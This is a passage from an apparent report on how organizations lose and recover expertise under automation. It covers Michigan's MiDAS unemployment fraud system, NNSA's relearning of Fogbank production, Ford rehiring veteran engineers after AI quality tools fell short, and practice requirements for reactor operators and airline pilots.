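Claimants and their lawyers were among the first to make the problem public. In July 2015, the radio network Michigan Public (2015) reported that a man named Patterson had spent $2,000 of his tax money on a lawyer to fight a fraud charge, and that the judge found no evidence of fraud. Steve Gray, who directed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Project and heard from many such people, said he had noticed a jump in fraud cases around the time the new system arrived. Other claimants had already sued state officials in April. A television station also ran a series on people MiDAS had wrongly accused (FOX 17, *State audit shows UIA computer failures*, 2016).

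Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". A 2021 District Court ruling in the same lawsuit recounts his testimony, but the court could not establish which director he had told. The ruling also says that Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, turned off the automated fraud decisions around August 2015 because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often.

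In July 2015 the state's Auditor General criticized the agency's handling of returned mail. In November the US Department of Labor reported that the agency had violated federal law in several ways. It had found intent to commit fraud without any staff assessment, often because a claimant had not responded, and had sometimes used estimated wages to establish an overpayment. In April 2016 the Auditor General reported that the agency needed to do more to obtain supporting information and to tell claimants why it had accused them. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of all the cases, and the agency agreed to conduct one when it settled with the claimants who had sued in April 2015.

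### What appeals can show

An appeal can expose an error even if nobody still at the agency knows how to do the work. Claimants know which weeks they worked and may have pay slips to prove it. A judge must know what the law requires for a finding of fraud, but does not need to understand how the agency matches wage records. Patterson won because the agency had no evidence against him. An advocate who hears about many such cases, as Gray did, can also see a pattern that a single claimant would miss.

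The results of these appeals were a clear warning. In February 2016, the Auditor General found that the fraud finding had been affirmed in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), which does not give the number of appeals.

But appeals are a poor measure of the overall error rate, because few people make them. Only 4,955 findings from the MiDAS period were resolved through appeals, against 62,784 that nobody appealed. If a is the share of findings that people appeal and r is the share of those that judges overturn, the share of all findings that are wrong lies between

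a × r and a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit assumes that every unappealed finding is right, the upper limit assumes that every unappealed finding is wrong, and both assume that the judges are correct. In Michigan, the share of findings appealed (a) was about 7.3 percent. If the auditor's figure applied to all of these appeals, the share reversed (r) was 92 percent, and the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 7 to 99 percent. An agency that treated unappealed findings as correct would have estimated an error rate of 7 percent. The later review reversed 70 percent of the unappealed findings, so that estimate would have been far too low.

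Reviewing a random sample of unappealed findings would narrow the range of possible error rates at modest cost. But reviewers who do not know the work tend to miss errors and so underestimate the rate.

### Late appeals and errors that nobody reports

Appeals also correct errors late. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two people whom the agency eventually cleared of fraud. In July 2014, the agency posted its finding against Teddy Broe to an online account he no longer used. He appealed in April 2015. The agency took his tax refunds in May, at first rejected his appeal as too late, and did not clear him until November. Grant Bauserman appealed on time after the agency notified him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015 and did not withdraw the accusation until the end of September.

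Bauserman's class action took much longer. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). That was more than eight years after the agency stopped making these decisions automatically. A supervisor who waits for the courts to find errors will learn of them far too late to prevent harm.

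Complaints help only if they reach someone who can act on them. The head of the unit that collected overpayments testified that she had no power to stop collection. When people called her staff with questions about the decision itself, the staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers.

Claimants are much less likely to complain about errors in their favor, and in Michigan it took auditors to find them. Before MiDAS, the Auditor General reported that the agency had missed an estimated $260 million in overpayments and fraud, though the agency disputed the report (Michigan Public, 2011). Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that a later audit found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Michigan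 Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had also set penalties too low at least 49.4 percent of the time, and that auditors blamed faulty programming of MiDAS. Because people have no reason to appeal a penalty that is too low, anyone who relied on appeals alone would conclude that the system was always too harsh and might overcorrect.

### Whether lost expertise was to blame

The agency reportedly cut about a third of its staff when MiDAS arrived. The District Court's detailed 2020 account does not mention such a cut, and its findings point mostly to other causes. The remaining staff were certainly under pressure. According to Government Technology, CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, said in September 2014 that old cases made up 33 percent of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because of data converted from earlier systems.

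But the agency had people who could see what was wrong with the rules, including Geskey and the staff who went to the director. CSG had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. Because the law required proof of intent, some of this hesitation was probably sound judgment. Some may also have been laxity, since the Auditor General had earlier complained about missed fraud. Either way, the design removed a judgment that experienced staff had been making. This is almost the reverse of AccComp, where the accountants had lost a skill that managers thought they still had.

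At least some of the blame belongs to the agency rather than its contractors. The District Court's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022) records one witness's testimony that the agency alone set the rules that both MiDAS and the agency's staff applied. FAST Enterprises, which designed the software, argued that the agency was treating unanswered questionnaires as fraud before the company was involved. If so, automation applied an existing bad rule to many more cases.

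The agency also had a financial reason not to check its fraud decisions closely. A state fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). False accusations brought in revenue as long as they went undiscovered, though this does not prove that anyone designed MiDAS to raise money.

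Moffett-Massey argued that automated decisions of this kind were new and that the agency had seen nothing forbidding them. When the Department of Labor objected in September 2015, she replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" reading the federal rules and had found no such limit. She also testified that she had known of no problems with the system apart from occasional hiccups. The agency pointed out that people often bring new facts to an appeal, and it held claimants responsible for keeping their contact details up to date.

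This defense partly succeeded in court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the majority granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful in these claimants' circumstances. But the same judges wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program decide what a claimant had intended, or to spread income across weeks.

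After August 2015, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case. The agency could therefore still find or train people to do the work. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that administrative judges reversed or changed its decision in 41 percent of all the cases they heard in the year to September 2016. That figure covers more than fraud and may include decisions from the MiDAS period, but it gives little reason to think turning off the automation was enough.

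## Fogbank, a material whose makers had retired

When Michigan turned off its automated fraud decisions, trained staff could take over the cases. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, had hardly any experienced staff to call on when it decided in 2000 to resume making a classified material code-named Fogbank. The plant had closed in the 1990s, and most of the people who had run it were gone. No AI was involved, and the staff left after the government stopped making the material. The case therefore isn't evidence of how people lose skill while software does their job, but it does show how far an organization can get with old records after the people who did the work have left.

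### What remained in 2000

The main public account of the delay is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left. The only old Fogbank facility still standing at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee was a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

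NNSA disputed part of this in a list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. The agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It said the difficulties were to be expected when starting production of something so complex, but conceded that retirements had made the task harder. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the agency had enough on paper to design a process and GAO never claimed that every record was gone.

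NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the program's highest risks, and it had a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, it would experiment in the pilot plant and work on a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA did not carry out any of this properly. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warhead programs. Work resumed in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less than they had planned. The agency dropped the substitute early on because computer models could not yet show that it would perform identically, the Navy preferred a material with a proven record, and NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank, having done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had warned that the assumption "we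 did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

The new plant opened about a year late. Nobody had built a manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, so the site was also out of practice at opening one. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and disagreed with NNSA about the safety rules. The manager of the warhead program reported the problem to headquarters but had no authority over the construction.

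In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. Despite an emergency effort called "Code Blue", it missed the deadline.

| Milestone | Original plan | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| New plant starts operating | March 2005 | about a year later |
| First refurbished warhead | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy starts replacing old warheads | April 2008 | April 2009 (revised plan) |

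GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute, which it resumed work on in 2007. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The total was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion NNSA then expected the whole program to cost, although GAO criticized NNSA's cost estimates as inconsistent.

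Lost knowledge does not explain all of the delay. GAO mostly blamed NNSA for not following its own plan, and noted that the plant's late opening matched the program's delay almost exactly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also read the report as evidence of poor planning and management. The dates support this view. NNSA said it had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened, which was as long as it had originally allowed. Relearning the process may therefore have taken about as long as expected, with the overrun coming from the late start. However, the second year included an emergency effort across several laboratories and plants, so the work might have taken longer at a normal pace.

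### A process that followed the records

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which worked on the warhead, gave its account in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, published on the defense news site TWZ, quotes and summarizes that article.

Most of the people who had worked on the original production were no longer available, so staff reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a new facility that met modern health and safety requirements. The product was not right, even though it was purer than the old material.

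The cause was the way one ingredient was prepared. Modern cleaning removed an impurity that the older methods had left behind, and the original product had depended on it. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, presumably because the ingredient they received contained enough of it. Once NNSA understood this, it changed the process so that the product was as impure as before, and it requalified the process in 2008.

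The original workers' process depended on a condition that nobody had noticed, and it would have kept working as long as nobody cleaned that ingredient more thoroughly. This is a different problem from tacit knowledge, where workers use a skill they can't describe.

### What a specification and an interview leave out

A specification lists the conditions its writers know to be important. It often sets a maximum for contamination but no minimum, so a cleaner ingredient will pass. A reviewer who checked the new Fogbank process against such a specification would have approved it. NNSA found the fault because it also tested the finished material. It could see that something was wrong without knowing about the impurity, but it needed to know about the impurity to fix the problem.

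The same thing can happen in an office, as in this invented example. An accounts department pays its suppliers every Friday because a bank courier once came that day. Suppliers send about 1,000 invoices a week and correct 20 of them within a few days. By Friday the clerk has both versions and pays the right one. The department then installs a system that pays every invoice on the day it arrives. The system follows all the written rules and pays up to 20 wrong amounts a week. A reviewer who compares each payment with its invoice will find they match.

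Interviewing the clerk before she retired might not have helped. If someone had asked her why the department paid on Fridays, she would have mentioned the courier. But in an exit interview, experts can describe what they did even if they never knew why it mattered. The Fogbank workers could have told an interviewer how they cleaned the ingredient, and years later that description might have shortened the search. So an interviewer should ask about ordinary routines, equipment and supplies as well as what the expert considers important. An AI interviewer could collect more of this detail from more people, but it would have no better way of knowing which details will matter.

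Written requirements can also outlast the reasons for them. GAO's report covers a second weapon, for which NNSA ran tests to meet a requirement from the 1960s. The military no longer needed the requirement, but no one told NNSA for two years, and the military took another two to formally change it. In the meantime, NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a new material, partly to meet that requirement. The engineers knew what the requirement was but had to rely on the military to tell them it no longer served a purpose.

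The Air Force officer assigned to oversee that work from day to day lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job, according to Air Force officials. NNSA departed substantially from the agreed test plan, and the Air Force did not object to the missing tests until most of the testing was over and full production was about to begin. The officer had access to the laboratories and plants and met their staff regularly, but he apparently could not recognize which changes were serious.

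### Old samples, old records and experiments

The makers of Fogbank found the cause by comparing the new material with historical samples and records, and by experiment. All three were necessary. The records described the process but not the importance of the impurity. An old sample retains its properties even if nobody recorded them, so a comparison can reveal a difference that nobody was looking for. But it may turn up several differences, most of them harmless, and finding the one that matters requires changing the conditions and seeing how the product changes.

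Offices can keep reference samples too. The hypothetical accounts department could run an old month's invoices through the new system in the order they arrived and compare the results with what the clerk paid. The 20 corrected invoices a week would stand out. To do this, the department must have kept the original inputs, with their dates, and the final payments from before the changeover. Old decisions are a weaker standard than old Fogbank because the clerks may have been wrong. If Michigan's unemployment agency had tested new software against its earlier fraud findings, a match would have shown only that the software repeated them.

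Los Alamos National Laboratory has since tried to save more from another closed plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, whose former work it is taking over. An employee once went there to scan some of the technical reports, but most of the archive stayed behind. The laboratory revived the effort in 2019 and has been moving and digitizing hundreds of boxes, though when it described the project, staff could quickly open only about a quarter of the technical reports electronically. It has also employed people from the old plant, including an engineer who worked there for 18 years and returned to similar work as a contractor. He can explain what the reports mean and use them to correct his memory.

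### How much the recovery proves

NNSA did get its material back, and by August 2009 it was calling the new Fogbank as good as the original, if not better. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency had only needed to give some emphasis to restarting production. The group favors eventual disarmament and was answering people who used the Fogbank trouble to argue for new warhead designs, so it had a reason to understate the loss and they had a reason to overstate it. The group is right that the knowledge was not gone for good, but "some emphasis" understates a recovery that took eight years, a new plant and a national emergency effort.

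Few organizations could have done the same. NNSA had a working pilot plant and could call on several national laboratories and commercial firms. The old warheads were still in service, so the original product still existed. The Navy could wait, at some cost, by replacing aging parts in the warheads it already had. A company that has to pay insurance claims this week has no such fallback. The accounting firm that lost its asset accounting skills had less money than NNSA, but it could send people on courses, which don't exist for Fogbank, and hire its former vendor.

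It also helped that NNSA could test the finished material against a definite requirement, so it could tell whether an experiment had worked. In work such as deciding whether a claimant intended fraud, however, staff may disagree about the right answer, and an organization that has lost its experienced people may have no reliable way to judge its attempts.

### Deciding what to forget

Closing the plant was not obviously a mistake. According to NNSA, the decision to stop making Fogbank came in the early 1990s, before anyone had planned to refurbish this warhead. It would have been hard to justify keeping a full production team in practice for a product nobody expected to need. Management researchers call this loss of knowledge organizational forgetting, and they do not regard all of it as harmful. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an article based on a multi-year study, argues that companies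 should deliberately drop some of what they know, such as bad habits picked up from a partner, and take care to keep the rest.

That is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the organization does not know what it will need, or even what it knows. The research offers limited help. *Conclusions and New Avenues for Research*, a chapter in a handbook on organizational learning, reports that the organizations studied spent much more time trying to unlearn things, or trying not to forget them, than creating or transferring knowledge. It also reports that scholars had largely neglected knowledge loss and were still theorizing without much evidence.

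The Fogbank case suggests that an organization can guard against losing knowledge without keeping everyone who has it. Storing samples and detailed records costs little compared with keeping a workforce, and people can relearn the work in a small pilot plant. These measures help only if an organization uses them in time, and NNSA underfunded its pilot plant for part of the period when it had the most to learn. The problem has also come back. TWZ reports that in March 2020 a GAO director, Allison Bawden, reminded Congress of Fogbank when she warned that future weapons would need newly made explosives, some of which NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

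## Ford's return to veteran engineers, and other companies that rehired after AI cuts

NNSA could find very few people who had ever made Fogbank. Car engineers are far more common, so when Ford decided that its quality checks were missing too much, it could still hire people who knew what to look for. In June 2026 the company told reporters that about 350 experienced engineers had been central to its recovery from years of expensive defects. Ford's statements support only part of the account in many headlines, which was that the company had fired its engineers, replaced them with AI and then had to ask them back.

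### What Ford said

Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* gives the fullest account of Ford's press call on June 24. Over three years, Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards". Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been relying more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product.

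The company's written statements are vaguer about AI, and they differ on how many engineers it hired and whether some were promoted from within. The day after the call, Ford (2026) announced that it had hired "roughly 300 veteran engineers", without mentioning any failure of AI. A spokesperson told Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, that the company had hired more than 350. By July 2, Ford was saying that it had added the 350 "through internal promotions or new talent", in a statement printed by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. An Associated Press story carried by KSL used the phrase "hired or promoted".

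About 350 people probably moved into specialist posts between 2023 and 2026, from both inside and outside Ford, and an unknown number of them were former employees returning. That number matters because promoting an engineer who never left is not rehiring. It would mean Ford still had some of the knowledge and wasn't using it, which fits Poon's admission that the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

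The claim that Ford laid off engineers to replace them with AI does not appear in any of these statements. It appears in Ziegler's *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (2026) and in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Carscoops' *Ford Cut 7,000 Jobs, Now It's Paying To Get That Experience Back* (2026) instead traces the shortage of expertise to a 2019 restructuring in which Ford cut 7,000 jobs to flatten its management and become more agile. On this account, the engineers left first, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the tools then failed to make up for their lost knowledge. Jacobs similarly writes, in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, that Ford's executives believe much of the departing engineers' knowledge was undocumented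 and never reached the data used to train the tools.

### What the veterans did

Poon's mistake resembles the one that a reviewer of the new Fogbank process could have made. A tool that checks a new part against a list of design requirements will miss any fault that the list doesn't cover, while an engineer who saw a similar part crack two models ago might object. (Jacobs has Poon saying "adjusting" the requirements where other reports have "ingesting", which would mean that Ford had also changed the list.)

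Ford freed the veterans from daily production schedules and made them internal auditors of its designs. They run mandatory weekly reviews to identify possible part failures before the drawings reach a factory. They also teach younger engineers and, according to Galhotra and Poon, have helped reprogram the AI tools. Ford has said little about what the reprogramming involved. Jacobs describes it as shaping how the company collects and interprets the data it feeds to its models, which might include recording which early signs preceded which past failures.

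Carscoops gives details of only one defect that Ford's experts caught. Before the launch of a new option on the Explorer, an expert named Samuel Matt and his team found during testing that part of its manual tailgate closure didn't work. It is unclear whether an automated test would have missed the problem.

Ford had tried adding people before. White reported for Reuters that the company's Kentucky truck plant took on 300 quality inspectors and more engineers for the launch of a redesigned Super Duty pickup. According to Carscoops, that 2023 launch still brought hundreds of defects and cost Ford $1 billion, because it had to slow production and hold finished trucks for manual inspection. The inspectors may have done their job well, but inspectors at the end of the line can find a design fault but not prevent it, and somebody then has to fix it in every truck already built.

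Ford kept its automated checkers. Rogelberg describes a vision system that uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line and alerts the operator when something is wrong. It runs in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. Such a system can detect a loose hose, but it can't detect that an engineer chose the wrong hose if that hose is properly connected. Ford therefore uses the machine for checks that have a settled answer and are repeated millions of times, and leaves experienced people to judge whether the design is right. This arrangement covers two of a supervisor's tasks, detecting errors and deciding what counts as correct, but it provides little evidence of whether the veterans could take over the automated checks if they failed.

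### The quality score and the savings

The main evidence that this worked is a survey. JD Power (2026) asked 78,514 people who had bought or leased new cars about problems in the first 90 days, and added repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, the fewest of any mass-market brand. IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026) puts Ford's score a year earlier at 193.

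| | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 41 |
| Whole industry | 192 | 175 | 17 |

Ford started almost exactly at the industry average. If it had improved only as much as the industry did, it would have scored 176, so 24 points of its 41-point improvement need an explanation specific to Ford.

The veteran engineers are one of many things that may explain Ford's quality gains. In 2023 Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one organization. It replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It also brought suppliers in earlier, and it credits that change with a 30 percent drop in launch issues. It set up a 40-person software quality team, added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests, and extended vehicle testing to the equivalent of 15 years or 225,000 miles. Ford says its largest gain was in infotainment and came from better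 software, an area where reviews by hardware engineers would probably help least.

The timing doesn't show whether the veterans caused the improvement either. Ford hired them over three years, and 41 points of improvement came in the third. A delayed effect is plausible because engineers review a design long before the car goes on sale, but the reorganization and the work with suppliers could just as well have had a delayed effect.

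The survey is also a poor measure of what veteran engineers are supposed to be good at. It counts annoyances as well as defects, and better cupholders contributed more than any other change to the industry's improvement this year. A part that breaks in its fourth year doesn't affect the score. Recalls would show such failures, and IBTimes UK reports that Ford issued a record 153 recall campaigns in 2025 and is still the most recalled carmaker in the United States. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is fair because many of them concern cars designed before the veterans arrived. But that also means the recall figures aren't yet evidence that the veterans have helped.

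Ford's cost claims also don't separate the veterans' work from everything else that affected costs. Jim Farley, the chief executive, spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in lower warranty and recall costs, and Poon cited a $500 million fall in warranty costs in 2025, according to Ford's account of an awards event for its quality teams. Transport Topics and Rogelberg both wrote that Ford expects $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year, but in its second-quarter results Ford describes a drive to cut those costs by $1 billion. Ford's version is much more plausible, because White reported that the company had spent $4.17 billion on warranty claims alone in a single earlier year. The saving includes materials, so a cheaper part would count toward it as much as a prevented fault.

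Ford could get better evidence from its own records by counting the faults that weekly reviews found in designs that had already passed its tools' checks. It could also compare vehicle models the veterans reviewed early with those they reviewed late. Its public statements in June included neither. Farley gave most of the credit to "old-fashioned hard work" by the whole team, which may be true but can't be tested.

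He is less confident that the improvement will last. According to Ámbito's *El CEO de Ford admitió el error que la marca repitió*, he said he had watched Ford fall in love with quality and then abandon it four times. Managers at AccComp also had no reason to pay for skill while the results looked good. A company that values its experts only after a run of defects will tend to neglect them again once they have fixed the problems.

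### Reversals in customer service

Two other companies reversed course in customer service, where mistakes show up faster. Klarna, a Swedish "buy now, pay later" lender, had said that a chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service workers, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. It began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs. It is unclear from KSL's story whether the recruits had worked at Klarna before, but that experience may not have been necessary if new staff can learn the job quickly.

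The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 redundancies in August 2025, weeks after announcing them. It had introduced a voice bot to answer customers' calls and concluded too soon that it no longer needed the staff. This mistake was about as easy to notice and correct as any could be. The bank knew who the 45 people were, and they had not had time to forget the work. Having too few people on the phones also lengthens the queue, which any manager can see without knowing how to handle a call. By contrast, a design fault or a missing entry in a client's accounts can go unnoticed for years.

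Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Associated Press that companies replacing people with AI often miss the work employees do beyond their job descriptions. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, added that companies spend too little time working out where people add value in a process. This is hard to work out from written procedures. In the accounting office Suchman studied, the procedures left out the clerk's detective work.

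### How often companies rehire

The Associated Press says it is unclear how common these reversals are, though they happen often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang".

The most quoted evidence is a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half of hiring managers in fields including finance, marketing, law and health. Some said their companies had cut jobs mainly because of AI or automation, then hired again for the same or similar roles. The most common reasons they gave included that more human oversight was needed than expected and that the technology couldn't replicate institutional knowledge.

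Press accounts disagree about whether the 32 percent who reported rehiring are a share of all the managers or only of those whose companies had cut jobs because of AI. Suppose that 40 percent of the managers worked for companies that had made such cuts. If the figure is a share of all the managers, then 80 percent of those at companies that made cuts reported a reversal, which suggests that AI cuts usually fail. If it is a share only of managers at companies that made cuts, then about 13 percent of all the managers reported a reversal, and about two thirds of the cuts seem to last, at least for a while.

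Even with the right denominator, the question is a fairly loose measure of rehiring. It would count a company that cut 500 jobs and refilled three, or one that gave an old job to a new person who lacked the former employee's knowledge. Several managers may also work for the same company, so the share of managers can't be read as a share of companies.

Robert Half also earns money when companies hire. Its findings may still be right, but that interest is a reason to check the exact question and sample before relying on them. SHL, which sells employment tests, has a similar interest. Lucy Beaumont, one of its senior vice presidents, says that rehiring is "happening in real time" and that companies often do it quietly because shareholders liked the original cuts. Her explanation is reasonable, but it is based on her impression rather than a count of companies.

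Payroll records would avoid some of these problems because they show whether a person returned to the same employer. But they would miss companies that hired someone new for the old job, and they would not show whether AI was the reason for the dismissal or the return.

Many companies have announced cuts without announcing any reversal. The Associated Press names Microsoft, Barclays and Kroger among those that cited AI in job cuts in 2026, and reports no rehiring at any of them. Some companies on its list cut jobs to free up money for investing in AI, so their cuts don't show whether AI could do the work. Where AI did take over the work, companies may not have reversed their cuts because they no longer needed those employees, or because the errors have not yet surfaced, as at AccComp, whose clients had no complaints about its asset accounting for seven years.

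### When rehiring can work

An organization whose errors stay hidden has no reason to rehire anyone who left. Ford's defects would have shown up in recalls, warranty bills and an annual survey of its customers even if nobody still at the company could recognize a bad design.

Former employees must also be available and willing to return. Beaumont says that people replaced with AI lose trust in the company, ask for more money, and want to know how AI will affect future staffing. Holtom advises them to seek a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause. A company that waits until it is in trouble should therefore expect to pay more than it saved on their salaries, if it can rehire them at all.

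Their knowledge must also be current. Engineers who had spent the intervening years at a supplier or a rival were less likely to have lost their skills, because they had kept practicing, but they would not know why Ford had designed a part a certain way. Retired Ford employees might remember the reasons but be out of date on the software. Ford's mix of the two, plus people who had never left, was probably better than any one group. A company with an unusual process has no rivals or suppliers to hire from and must depend on its own former staff, whose numbers shrink every year.

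Hiring from elsewhere works for Ford because other companies trained engineers and kept them in practice, and it would work less well if they all stopped. Detroit's three big carmakers have cut more than 20,000 white-collar jobs in recent years, according to IBTimes UK. Cuts like these make veterans easier to hire for a while because more are looking for work. But if the same companies also hire fewer beginners, there will be fewer veterans later, and no single company can fix that by offering higher pay, because it would only be taking experts from another.

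IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, partly so that it still has experts later. This is a better answer to the long-term problem than rehiring, though IBM may still hire few beginners if it was hiring very few before. Ford's veterans are also supposed to teach their successors, but there may be few successors to teach if Farley is right in predicting that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers. Beginners must also do enough of the work themselves to learn from it. In Anthropic's trial with software engineers, those who used an AI assistant learned less about the task. IBM will not know for years whether its recruits have learned to tell when the AI is wrong.

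## Practice requirements for pilots and reactor operators, and the decline measured in colonoscopy

Ford could spend three years hiring engineers with the skills it needed, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects may have seconds to take over. US regulators therefore require pilots and reactor operators to keep practicing while their automation works. Most of that automation is older than today's AI, but the rules specify how much practice a person needs before anyone may rely on them.

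### Seven shifts a quarter

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run the controls of US reactors. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, an operator at a power reactor must work in that role for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep a license active. This is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of full-time work.

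A reactor operator who doesn't meet the practice requirement must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction before resuming, including a full tour of the plant and all the procedures for handing over a shift. The operator therefore catches up on the current state of the plant as well as on the job.

A quiet shift counts as much as an eventful one, so an operator could meet the minimum without ever handling a serious fault. To address this, the regulations require a training program that repeats at least every two years. They list 27 operations and faults for operators to practice if they apply to the plant's design. Operators must cover 12 of these every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years. One of the 15 is the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators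 can practice on a simulator if it behaves like the plant and has similar controls. The NRC can also approve a plant's own program in place of the standard one if the plant designed it by a systematic method.

Operators take a written examination in each program and an operating test every year. Supervisors or trainers also observe them, and anyone who does badly enters an accelerated program. Lectures cover reactor theory, and operators must keep up with changes to the plant's design and procedures. Both give them some of the knowledge they would need to judge whether a procedure still makes sense.

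These requirements maintain a skill that operators already have, since they must qualify before they get a license. An organization whose experienced staff have left can't start with seven shifts a quarter, because it has nobody to direct the first 40 hours.

The NRC's rules for reactor operators may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 directed the agency to revise its regulations, and *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026) includes operators' licenses in that work. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* places them under a broader proposal on reactor licensing and oversight. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" among the proposal's aims, which could mean fewer required shifts or only simpler paperwork. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*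 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the date for the final rule. The minimum of seven shifts was still in force in August 2026.

### Three landings in 90 days

The minimum for airline pilots is much simpler. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, pilots may not serve on an airliner unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of airplane within the preceding 90 days. They can make these in an approved simulator if a qualified person fills every crew position and nobody uses the simulator's controls to skip parts of the flight.

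A pilot who misses the minimum must pass a harder test, making three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. These must include a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for more maneuvers before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

The regulation covers only the beginning and end of a flight, and it does not require pilots to fly any of the three landings by hand. A pilot could therefore satisfy it while doing very little of what the automation normally does. Airline pilots must also meet separate training and checking requirements.

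In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The FAA reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a government and industry working group recommended giving pilots opportunities to practice.

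A 2016 review by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA had asked for more manual practice but was not well positioned to determine how often pilots flew manually. The finding is ten years old and doesn't show what the FAA measures now, but a company that merely encourages its staff to work without AI now and then could easily make the same mistake.

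### Which flying skills fade

Casner and co-authors (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the airplane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step or recognizing that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and because it did not follow the pilots over time, it shows that their thinking skills were weaker when tested but only suggests that those skills had faded more.

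Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown precision approach, in which the pilot follows a fixed path down to the runway. According to Gan and Gan, recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Earlier simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked manual handling to recent flying.

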